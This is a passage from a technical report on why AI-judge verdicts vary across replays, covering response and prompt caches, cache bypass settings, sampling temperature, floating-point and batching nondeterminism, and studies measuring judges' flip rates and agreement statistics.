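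*TweakLLM* (2025) measured such errors on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that did not fit the new question. Raising the threshold to 0.97 and re-ranking the matches with a second model reduced this to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused. The error rate may well be higher for judge prompts, because the long rubric they share makes them look alike.

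The semantic cache from Portkey, another gateway, has a default similarity threshold of 0.95 and compares only the user's part of the prompt, ignoring the system prompt, where many teams put the rubric. Such a team could rewrite its rubric completely and still receive verdicts based on the old one. Portkey also replaces any expiry setting below its 60-second minimum with the default of seven days, so a team that sets 30 seconds to keep its replays nearly fresh could receive verdicts up to a week old.

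| Store | On by default? | What forms the key | Default expiry | What a hit does to a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Yes | Provider, request, settings, prompt variables, repeat number | 14 days | A rerun returns the stored set of repeats |
| Inspect AI | No | Model name and address, messages, settings, tools, epoch number | 1 week | A rerun returns the stored set of epochs |
| lmms-eval, current cache | No | Model, task and its configuration, document number, settings | No time limit given | At temperature 0, replays copy the stored reply |
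| DSPy | Yes | All request arguments except credentials | Size limits only | Later calls copy the first, even in a new session |
| OpenRouter | No | API key, model, endpoint, streaming mode, request body | 5 minutes | Replays sent one after another copy the first |
| Cloudflare | No | Provider, endpoint, model, credentials, request body | Set by the user, up to one month | Replays copy the first until it expires |
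| Portkey, semantic mode | No | Similar user text, with the same model and settings | 7 days | A replay may return another transcript's verdict |

### The provider's prompt cache

Model providers run a different kind of cache, called a prompt cache. Before answering a prompt, a model computes intermediate values for every token in it. The prompt cache stores these values for the beginning of the prompt, so a later request with the same beginning can skip that part of the work. The model still generates a new answer, so a replay that hits the prompt cache doesn't return the old verdict.

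OpenAI says that prompt caching does not change how the model generates output, and adds that identical requests "are not guaranteed to produce identical outputs". Anthropic goes further in *Prompt caching*, promising a response identical to the one the user would have received without the cache. This presumably means that the cache leaves the generation process unchanged, since two calls at a temperature above 0 can return different text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested inference software and found that reusing a prefix can still change some individual answers, because it can slightly alter the arithmetic.

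Replays benefit from the prompt cache because they send the same long prompt many times. At OpenAI's rates for most of its recent models, the input for ten requests that share a fully cached prompt costs 2.15 times as much as the input for one uncached request, instead of ten times. The team should normally leave the prompt cache as it was in the original run and log how many input tokens each replay read from it, which OpenAI's replies give in the `cached_tokens` field. A large number there does not mean the verdict is old.

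To test the prompt cache itself, the team has to turn it off. UK AISI names Anthropic as the only provider that allows this, but OpenAI now describes a way to do it for GPT-5.6 and later models. The team selects "explicit" caching in the request and marks no part of the prompt for storage.

### Bypassing a cache without editing the prompt

A common way to bypass an exact-match cache is to add a random string, or nonce, to the prompt. This changes the cache key, so the request reaches the judge. Ayyagari suggests a meaningless nonce as an easy precaution for future studies. That may be good enough for averages over thousands of items, but in a replay the nonce changes the input being tested. Ten replays with ten nonces are ten slightly different prompts, and their verdicts estimate an average over those prompts. The nonce could tip the verdict on a borderline transcript, and at temperature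 0 it could even create variation that the original prompt would not show.

Adding a nonce (a unique string) to the prompt may not bypass a semantic cache, which can treat the new prompt as similar enough to the old one and return the old verdict. If the nonce is at the start of the prompt, replays also cost more, because the provider's prompt cache can't reuse anything after it.

Most of these products offer a control outside the prompt:

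| Software | Control |
|---|---|
| promptfoo | `--no-cache` |
| Inspect AI | Leave the `cache` option off for the judge |
| DSPy | Turn off both caches with `dspy.configure_cache()` |
| OpenRouter | Header `X-OpenRouter-Cache: false` |
| Cloudflare | Header `cf-aig-skip-cache: true` |
| Portkey | Header `x-portkey-cache-force-refresh: true` |

Another way to bypass the cache in DSPy is to attach a new `rollout_id` to each call. This doesn't change the prompt text, but DSPy's instructions call for using it with a non-zero temperature. If the judge originally ran at temperature 0, raising the temperature would change the experiment, so turning the caches off is better.

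Sending a new seed with each replay, as the procedure for estimating *p* already requires, also avoids many caches, because a key that covers the full request body changes with the seed. This protects against caches nobody knew about, but the team shouldn't rely on it. The settings in lmms-eval's key do not include the seed, and Cloudflare's custom keys leave out the request body.

The team has to bypass each cache layer separately. Promptfoo's `--no-cache` flag stops promptfoo from reading its own disk cache, but the request may then reach a gateway that has another cache.

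### Checking that the judge answered

After sending the replays, the team should look for evidence that each one caused a new computation. No single sign is reliable for every type of cache.

Providers normally attach a request identifier to each reply. If two replays have the same identifier, at least one is a copy. This can happen with an NVIDIA harness cache, which stores a reply's headers along with its content. Different identifiers are weaker evidence that the replies are new. OpenRouter creates an identifier for every cache hit, so five copies of one answer will have five different identifiers. This check only works with identifiers from the provider that ran the judge.

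Billed output tokens can help show whether a verdict is fresh. A fresh verdict uses at least a few output tokens, while OpenRouter reports zero tokens for a cache hit and DSPy returns an empty usage record. But a cache that stores the complete reply may also return the old token count, so the provider's billing record is better evidence than the count in the reply. Twenty uncached replays should add twenty charges to that record.

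Response time can reveal a cached verdict. In DSPy's example, the first call took 4.4 seconds and the cached one took 0.0005 seconds, which is faster than any remote model answers. A cache hit at a gateway takes longer because the request still has to cross the network, and some judges are fast even without a cache. Jev, a judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had a median response time of about 0.2 seconds. The team should therefore compare each replay with known fresh calls to the same judge rather than choose a fixed cut-off such as one second.

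**Server logs.** Cloudflare and OpenRouter mark each reply as a HIT or a MISS in a header, and Portkey's logs also distinguish exact hits from semantic ones. These records cover only the service's own cache. A MISS shows that the gateway forwarded the request, but requests that the harness answered from its own disk never appear in the gateway's log. If the team runs the judge on its own hardware, it can count the requests that reached the model.

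If the judge writes justifications, comparing their text can help show whether the replies were cached. Five long justifications that match word for word at a high temperature almost certainly came from a cache, but five replies that say only "unsafe" are no evidence either way.

A short trial makes these signs easier to interpret. The team sends an unimportant transcript twice with the cache on and confirms that the second call produces the expected signs of a hit. It then sends the transcript again with the bypass and confirms that those signs disappear. Without the cached calls, a missing "HIT" could mean that the team was looking in the wrong log.

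For recent OpenAI models, the team can also request a comparison with an earlier reply. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains why a request failed to reuse a stored prefix. One possible reason is that a different model processed the request, for example because of routing, an A/B test or a fallback. A replay answered by another model is fresh, but it does not belong in the estimate of *p* for the original judge.

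### The case for storing verdicts

Many developers want their judge to return the same verdict each time, and a cache gives them that. The evaluation library Ragas lists "Same inputs always return same results" as a benefit of its cache, under the heading of reproducibility. The cache does make the evaluation's output repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the judge would reach the same result again.

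Airbnb had stronger reasons for storing verdicts. Saberidokht reports that the same judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the engineers were often looking for improvements of only 1–3%. More than half of the outputs from the systems they compared were identical strings. Judging those strings again for each system could only add noise to the comparison, so Airbnb stored the judge's score for each output and reused it.

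Suppose a team compares two versions of a system on 1,000 transcripts, and 600 of the outputs are the same in both. For each of those 600, the judge returns its less common verdict 10% of the time. If the judge evaluates every output afresh, the two versions will receive different verdicts on about 108 of the identical outputs. Most of these differences cancel out, but the gap between the versions' overall scores will still typically move by about one percentage point by chance. Reusing stored verdicts removes this noise, because identical outputs then receive the same verdict.

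The remaining 400 outputs differ between the versions, and each has a stored score from a single draw. The cache makes the comparison on those outputs repeatable but no less noisy. Saberidokht's example of an unstable item has scores of 0.45, 0.83, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.60, which average about 0.66. If the cache had kept only the first score, it would have returned 0.45 in every later experiment.

A small drift in the overall score is also weak evidence that any one verdict is reproducible. Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged judge in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

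Saberidokht accepts that repeated sampling is good at finding unstable items, but considers it too expensive to apply everywhere. The cost is modest when the team replays only a few anomalous verdicts. The other objection is that a majority vote approaches the judge's central tendency, which may not be accurate. That is a good reason not to treat the majority verdict as the truth, but it doesn't count against measuring *p*, which describes only the judge's tendency.

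The team can therefore use stored verdicts to compare versions while using fresh ones to measure *p*, as long as the replays do not alter the store. Promptfoo's `--no-cache` leaves the store unchanged, but OpenRouter's option for clearing an entry replaces the old reply with the new one. If the team used that option halfway through a comparison, the first version of the evaluated system would keep its score from the original verdict, while the second could receive a different score for identical output.

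## Why identical inputs produce different verdicts

Even with the same input and no response caching, an AI judge can give different verdicts for two reasons. It usually chooses its words partly at random, and the computers that run it round their arithmetic slightly differently from one call to the next. The random choice normally has a much larger effect, and some judges have a setting that turns it off. Rounding is harder to control because on a hosted service it depends on other customers' activity.

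### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. That token joins the text, and the model repeats the process. If *z* stands for the raw scores and *T* for the temperature, the probability of token *i* is:

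P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a judge grades the Wi-Fi transcript with a single word, and at temperature 1 it gives "fail" a probability of 60% and "pass" 40%. Ten replays will return "fail" six times on average, and there is only a 0.6% chance that all ten will. At temperature 0, the same judge returns "fail" all ten times. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature for this judge and two others.

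| Temperature | "Fail" if 51% at temperature 1 | "Fail" if 60% at temperature 1 | "Fail" if 95% at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Temperature 0 hides how close a verdict was. As the bottom row shows, the judge returns "fail" every time, whether its probabilities are almost evenly split or overwhelmingly favor "fail".

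*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how temperature affects a judge of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The judge's mean scores still ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures.

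### How written reasoning makes a small difference grow

Many judges write a justification, or reason privately, before they give a verdict. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random choice can change everything after it, including the verdict.

Suppose the judge's justification of the Wi-Fi verdict opens with "The system refuses" 70% of the time and "The system reveals" 30% of the time. After the first opening, it goes on to "fail" with a probability of 5%. After the second, it dwells on the WEP sentence and goes on to "fail" with a probability of 95%. At temperature 1, the overall probability of "fail" is:

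0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32

The judge returns "fail" on about a third of its calls. Yet whichever opening it starts with, one answer has a probability of 95% by the time it writes its verdict, so the verdict token alone would make the judge look nearly certain.

At temperature 0, this judge always opens with "The system refuses" and always returns "pass", which is also its usual verdict at temperature 1. The verdict at temperature 0 can differ from the usual verdict at temperature 1. If one opening has a probability of 40% and leads to "fail", while two others have 30% each and lead to "pass", the judge returns "fail" every time at temperature 0 but "pass" 60% of the time at temperature 1.

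### Graders that run at the provider's default

If a harness doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this in aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool that Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) released in September 2025. The tool called its grader without a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdicts. Disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, so one run's verdict on such an item is close to random.

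*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, also left one judge's temperature unset. Its main judge ran at temperature 0, but its second, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at the default of 1.0. Sampling alone could cause some of the disagreement between two such judges.

If the log of the Wi-Fi verdict doesn't record a temperature, the team should look up the default that applied when the verdict was made and leave the field empty in the replays too. Setting it to 0 would make the verdicts more consistent, but the replays would use a different configuration from the original.

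### Why the arithmetic changes at temperature 0

With greedy decoding, the same scores always produce the same token, so any remaining variation must come from the scores. Computers hold most fractions only approximately, and the rounding errors in a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives two different totals:

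- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

If the two small numbers are added to each other first, their sum is just large enough to reach the next step, but if they are added to the running total one at a time, each is rounded away. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps, so both orders give the same total.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes of order to thread scheduling. A graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once, and they say the order in which it adds the threads' partial results can differ between runs. Horace He quotes their account in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and argues that it misses the main cause. The GPU routines that a language model uses to produce text, called kernels, almost never depend on which thread finishes first. In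 one test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and returned identical results each time. But when it multiplied only the first row of a 2,048-row matrix, the result differed from the first row it produced when multiplying the full matrix.

Thinking Machines Lab's explanation runs as follows:

1. A server collects the requests that are waiting and processes them together as a batch.
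2. In a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add up their partial totals.
3. A different split means a different order of addition, and so slightly different scores.
4. The size of the batch depends on how many requests other customers are sending at that moment.

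If the server received exactly the same batches again, it would produce exactly the same scores. A single customer cannot control the batches on a shared endpoint, so the scores look random to that customer. The kernels lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab expects the same problem on processors other than GPUs.

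The order of addition can also change with how the server divides up a single prompt. Servers often process a long prompt in chunks or reuse its beginning from the prompt cache. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 128 tokens that a kernel handles in blocks of 32. If all the tokens are new, the kernel uses four blocks. If 80 come from the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that treats the two groups separately uses three blocks for the first and two for the second, so it adds five partial sums instead of four. This can also happen across replays, when the first call processes the whole Wi-Fi transcript and later calls reuse its beginning.

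### How much of the text and the verdict changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the different texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

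All 1,000 texts were identical with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels are slower. In a speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The slowdown seems to have shrunk since then. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured a slowdown of about 4% in a recent version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. That figure is rough because Rane's GPU was running other jobs at the same time, and it isn't directly comparable with the earlier test, which used a different model and hardware.

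The verdict often stays the same when the model's wording changes. Rane gave a model with 4 billion parameters 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming at temperature 0, and software graded the answers by fixed rules. Restarting the model and sending the same questions again changed the wording of 24.6% of the answers but only 1.4% of the grades. Sending the questions in a different order changed the wording of 29% of the answers and 1.7% of the grades. Turning on prefix caching or chunked processing changed about as many grades as reordering did, and batch-invariant kernels removed all of these differences.

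In one of Rane's arithmetic problems, the model gave the correct answer, 26, in three runs. With prefix caching on, its text matched the earlier text for the first 46% of the characters. The model then added one word to a restated sentence, and its calculation ended at 13. Rane's experiment had no judge, so its percentages do not apply to "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. But a judge that reasons before its verdict also writes a long text in which one word can change what comes after it.

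Tamba tested graders in 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the number of changed verdicts. Some calls also set `top_k=1`, which allows only the most probable token, but verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed. Greedy decoding therefore cannot guarantee a repeatable verdict, and Yagubyan also found that some judges' verdicts changed at temperature 0. Because Tamba's items were close to the boundary between pass and fail, the result is weak evidence of how often verdicts on ordinary transcripts change.

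### Higher precision as a remedy

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition. The alternative is to let the order vary but make the rounding errors smaller, by computing in FP32 instead of BF16. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four models at temperature 0, each on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. Its outputs differed between set-ups on over 90% of 500 mathematics problems in BF16, but on 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on 30 competition problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and did not vary in FP32.

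FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. LayerCast kept the share of differing texts below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. The 12 set-ups they tested included changes of hardware, which batch-invariant kernels are not guaranteed to cover. Two types of GPU may give different results even if each one always gives the same result when a calculation is repeated.

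Lower precision, by contrast, can change verdicts. When Rane stored some of the model's intermediate values in an 8-bit format to save memory, 3.9% of the grades changed even with batch-invariant kernels. The 8-bit model would repeat its new grades on every call, so a provider that makes this switch to save money is in effect using a different judge.

A team that calls a judge through a provider's service normally cannot choose the model's kernels or number format. Of these controls, it can adjust only the temperature, and some providers no longer allow that.

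### Judges that no longer accept a temperature

Anthropic has deprecated the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, as Tamba notes. Claude Sonnet 5 does not support it either, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, nor does Claude Fable 5, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for students' programming notebooks, accept no temperature below 1. Many other models still allow greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, lists Gemma 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen's instruction-following models among those that apply the temperature setting when run without a reasoning option.

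An unsupported temperature setting may cause an error or be ignored, depending on the route the request takes. *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, describes requests to Opus 4.7 that failed on Amazon Bedrock because the editor was still sending a temperature. OpenRouter ignores the setting for the same model, and the request succeeds. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model warns that setting a temperature will cause no error and have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* checked this by sending one prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice at temperature 0. Both final answers were correct and identical, but the derivations differed.

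A log entry of "temperature: 0" does not prove that the judge used greedy decoding. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, puts an asterisk on its temperature-0 results for models that do not accept the setting. A replay record could flag these cases the same way.

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, AI graders marked the same homework from 23 students five times and attached a confidence label to each question. None of the confidence labels changed for GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature 0, but 7.9% changed for GPT-5 and 9.7% for GPT-5 mini, which do not accept it. The models differ in many other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. The study still advises against grading with models that cannot run at a low temperature unless people add stability checks and review the results.

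Some new models also make reasoning compulsory. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users can no longer turn off the model's thinking, which they could do at some settings of Claude Opus 5, and instead control its depth with an "effort" setting. Low effort would probably leave fewer places for two calls to diverge, but it also changes how the judge reaches its verdict. The default effort went from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a harness that doesn't set effort will get a different amount of reasoning when it moves to the newer model.

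### Which transcripts are exposed

At temperature 0, a small change in the scores affects the output only if it changes which token scores highest. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Rounding had shifted each word's probability by about three percentage points, which reversed their order.

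If a one-word judge gives "fail" a 60% probability and "pass" 40%, a shift of that size would not change its verdict at temperature 0, because "fail" would still lead by 57 to 43. If the split were 51 to 49, the verdict could change, and how often it did would depend on the traffic at the endpoint. At temperature 1, the same shift would lower the first judge's recurrence rate from 0.60 to 0.57, which is far too small a difference to notice in twenty replays.

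In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities change when a model processes the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts. In all four models they tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed substantially, while those near 0 and 1 changed much less. Since the models hardly differed in how much their probabilities changed, Fu and colleagues suggest that some give more stable answers because fewer of their tokens have probabilities in the middle range, or because they write less.

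For a judge that answers in one word, a verdict that changes at temperature 0 is therefore informative. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety judges, found such changes when judges chose the safer of two outputs. It argues that the changes may not be a defect, since they can mean that the judge rated the two outputs as about equally safe. This report would call such a case a borderline item, where greedy decoding hides most of the judge's division between the two answers.

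When a judge writes out its reasoning, a near tie between two tokens can occur at any point up to the verdict. Rane ranked the questions by the margin between the chosen tokens and their runners-up, and the 10% of questions with the narrowest margins accounted for 70% of the changed grades. Answer length predicted changes almost as well. On mathematics problems with long derivations, turning on one standard serving feature changed between 4.5% and 6.5% of the grades, compared with at most 0.4% on multiple-choice questions. Most near ties are harmless, because a judge that writes "courteous" instead of "polite" will usually reach the same verdict. The dangerous ones are between words like "refuses" and "reveals", because the rest of the justification depends on which word is chosen.

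| The judge's token probabilities | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0 on a shared endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One token far ahead at every step | Same verdict nearly every time | Same verdict |
| One-word verdict, 60% to 40% | A mixture, about six to four | Same verdict nearly every time |
| One-word verdict, almost 50% to 50% | A mixture, about half and half | Verdict may change with the load |
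| Near tie on an early word that decides the reasoning | A mixture of verdicts, each with a confident justification | Verdict may change with the load, each time with a confident justification |

Fu and colleagues suggest that evaluators could estimate the effect of numerical noise from the token probabilities of a single call, without repeating it. This would be easy for a judge that answers in one word, if the provider returns the probabilities. For a judge that reasons first, evaluators would need the probabilities for the whole text, because the verdict token can look certain even when an earlier word was a near tie. Claude Opus 5.5 returns its reasoning blocks without any text by default, so a team that uses it as a judge cannot check the reasoning for near ties and has to replay the call instead.

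## How often judges change their verdicts in repeated trials

In several studies, researchers sent AI judges the same items many times and counted how often the verdicts changed. The reported rates vary widely, partly because the judges and tasks differ and partly because the researchers measured agreement in different ways.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of minority verdicts on an item. Yagubyan gives a formula for *N* comparisons of two answers, A and B, in which the judge can also declare a tie:

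FR = 1 − max(*n*_A, *n*_B, *n*_tie) / *N*

Suppose 50 calls return A 29 times, B 14 times and a tie 7 times. The flip rate is 1 − 29/50, or 42%. The maximum flip rate is 50% with two possible verdicts and about 67% with three.

Two calls disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. If a judge returns "safe" on nine calls in ten, the flip rate (the share of calls that differ from the majority verdict) is 10%, but two calls disagree 18% of the time because either one can be the exception. The measured flip rate also depends on the number of calls. If a judge is evenly divided between two verdicts, its measured flip rate will average 25% over three calls, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty, because chance tends to produce a larger majority in a small sample. Studies with few repeats therefore understate how often a judge changes its verdict on items where it is divided.

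Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe between runs, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement they would expect if the same verdicts fell on the items at random, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and many researchers want at least 0.8. Suppose two runs of a safety judge agree on 95% of transcripts. If half of the verdicts are "unsafe", random verdicts would disagree 50% of the time, and alpha is 0.90. If only 5% are "unsafe", random verdicts would disagree 9.5% of the time, and alpha is 0.47. A judge that passes nearly everything can therefore have high raw agreement and a low alpha.

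For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In simplified form, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between repeats)

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a study of space-mission planning, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 20 of GPT-5's solutions five times each. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.75 for a single score (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.87) and 0.94 for the average of five scores. The average has a higher ICC because averaging removes much of the judge's noise but keeps the differences between solutions.

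Alpha and the ICC depend on the items as well as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-line checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.52 both for those verdicts and for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In a simulation with the error rate held at 4.7%, making the answers differ more from each other raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. So a low reliability figure may mean only that the items were very similar.

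### Fifty trials on each of 29 tasks

Yagubyan gives the fullest item-by-item results. The study covers 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics, with one answer to each task from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10.

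| Result for the comparisons | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, with 95% interval | 13.3% (7.7–19.4%) | 13.9% (7.7–20.3%) |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips in 50 calls | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0, 10 calls per task | 2.8% | 7.9% |

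The flip rate averages 13.6% across both judges. The medians are far lower because a minority of tasks pulls the mean up. Yagubyan also divides the tasks at a flip rate of 10%. The 14 tasks below 10% average 2.9%, and the other 15 average 23.6%. Dividing tasks by flip rate guarantees a gap between the groups, so the gap doesn't prove that there are two types of task. Judging by these averages, the 15 less stable tasks produced about 90% of all the minority verdicts.

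The two judges were sometimes unstable on different kinds of task. GPT-4o-mini flipped more often on coding (39%, against 22% for GPT-4.1-mini), while GPT-4.1-mini flipped more often on reasoning (32% against 11%) and ethics (27% against 0%). Each category had only two to four tasks, so one unusual task can change these figures a lot, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a transcript that gets inconsistent verdicts from one judge will also get them from another.

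The most unstable task, at 56%, was a reasoning task on which GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in 44% of calls. Yagubyan calls this worse than an even split, which is possible because the judge could declare a tie as well as pick a winner.

The separate scores help explain the flips. On average, GPT-4o-mini scored the two answers to a task within 0.19 points of each other, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them within 0.36 points. A judge choosing between answers it rates almost equally often has little basis for its choice. The scores also varied between calls, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single 8 and a single 9 are weak evidence that one answer is better.

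The ICC for these scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which Yagubyan considers mediocre. Zhu's warning applies here, because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If answer quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.92.

Yagubyan also converts the average flip rate into a "noise budget" of about 14 incorrect outcomes for a benchmark of 100 questions, each judged once. An outcome counts as incorrect here if it differs from the judge's own majority verdict, though the minority verdict may well be the right one.

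### What counted as a flip

These rates do not come from strict replays, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers on each of the 50 calls. This is good practice for ranking systems, but it changes the input between calls. A judge that always prefers the answer it reads first would return the same verdict every time on a frozen request. With random order, however, each answer would get about half of its votes, and counting votes by answer would give a flip rate near 50%. If the researcher counts votes by position instead, a judge that always prefers the same answer would appear to flip. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so it is unclear which method it used. Either way, some of the flips may come from the changing order.

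At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on seven of the 29 tasks, and on one of them its flip rate was 50%. Yagubyan suspects that small differences in the provider's computation caused the flips. But if the order of the answers also kept changing at temperature 0, a judge that always picked the first answer on that task would have a flip rate of about 50% even with no variation in the computation.

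The temperature-0 test could also have missed flips, because it used only ten calls per task. If the judge gives its less common verdict on an item once in 50 calls, ten calls will show no flips about 82% of the time.

Yagubyan describes the study as a stress test and chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Verdicts on an obvious refusal with no other content should change much less often. It is less clear how often they would change for the Wi-Fi transcript, because its sentence about WEP could make it as hard to judge as a close comparison. The results also call for caution because the confidence intervals are wide. Fifty calls per task measure each task fairly well, but the average covers only 29 tasks, and both judges come from one provider.

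### How many calls a majority needs

Yagubyan resampled the 50 calls for each task to estimate how often the majority verdict from fewer calls would match the majority verdict from all 50. A single call matched it 86.6% of the time. The table gives the number of calls needed for higher agreement.

| Tasks | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
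| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

According to the abstract, a 95% match takes 11 calls on average, rising to 15 for high-variance questions. In the table, however, 15 calls give those questions only a 90% match.

The study takes its reference verdict from the same 50 calls that it resamples. The curve therefore shows how quickly a small sample approaches the result of those 50 calls, which may differ from the judge's long-run majority. The two will match for an item on which the judge is steady. But if a judge prefers A to B by 52% to 48%, B will lead in about a third of 50-call samples, and the study would then use B as the reference verdict.

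Eleven calls is also an average over very different tasks. For an item with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 24%, the majority of 11 calls will match the judge's usual verdict about 97% of the time. At a flip rate of 45%, the majority of 11 calls will match it only 63% of the time, and increasing the number of calls to 51 raises this to 76%.

A majority vote also doesn't show whether the grader's individual verdicts are reproducible. If the grader returns "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript on four calls in ten, a majority vote over enough calls will return "safe" nearly every time, which hides the fact that the transcript is a borderline item.

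### Agreement across whole runs

Repeated trials of this kind go back at least to December 2024. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small open-weight models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, repeating each choice 100 times. The answers stayed in the same order and only the random seed changed, so this design is closer to a replay than Yagubyan's. The researchers measured reliability with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing on which 1 is perfect. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

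The same three judges reached about 0.99 on an easier task, in which they were shown the true answer and marked each response "correct" or "incorrect". Clear criteria and having only two possible verdicts probably help a lot. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters and are long out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested larger open-weight judges on three benchmarks. Each judge ran three times with the same prompts at temperature 0.6, and Krippendorff's alpha measured the agreement across runs. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, it chooses the better of two conversations or declares a tie.

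| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
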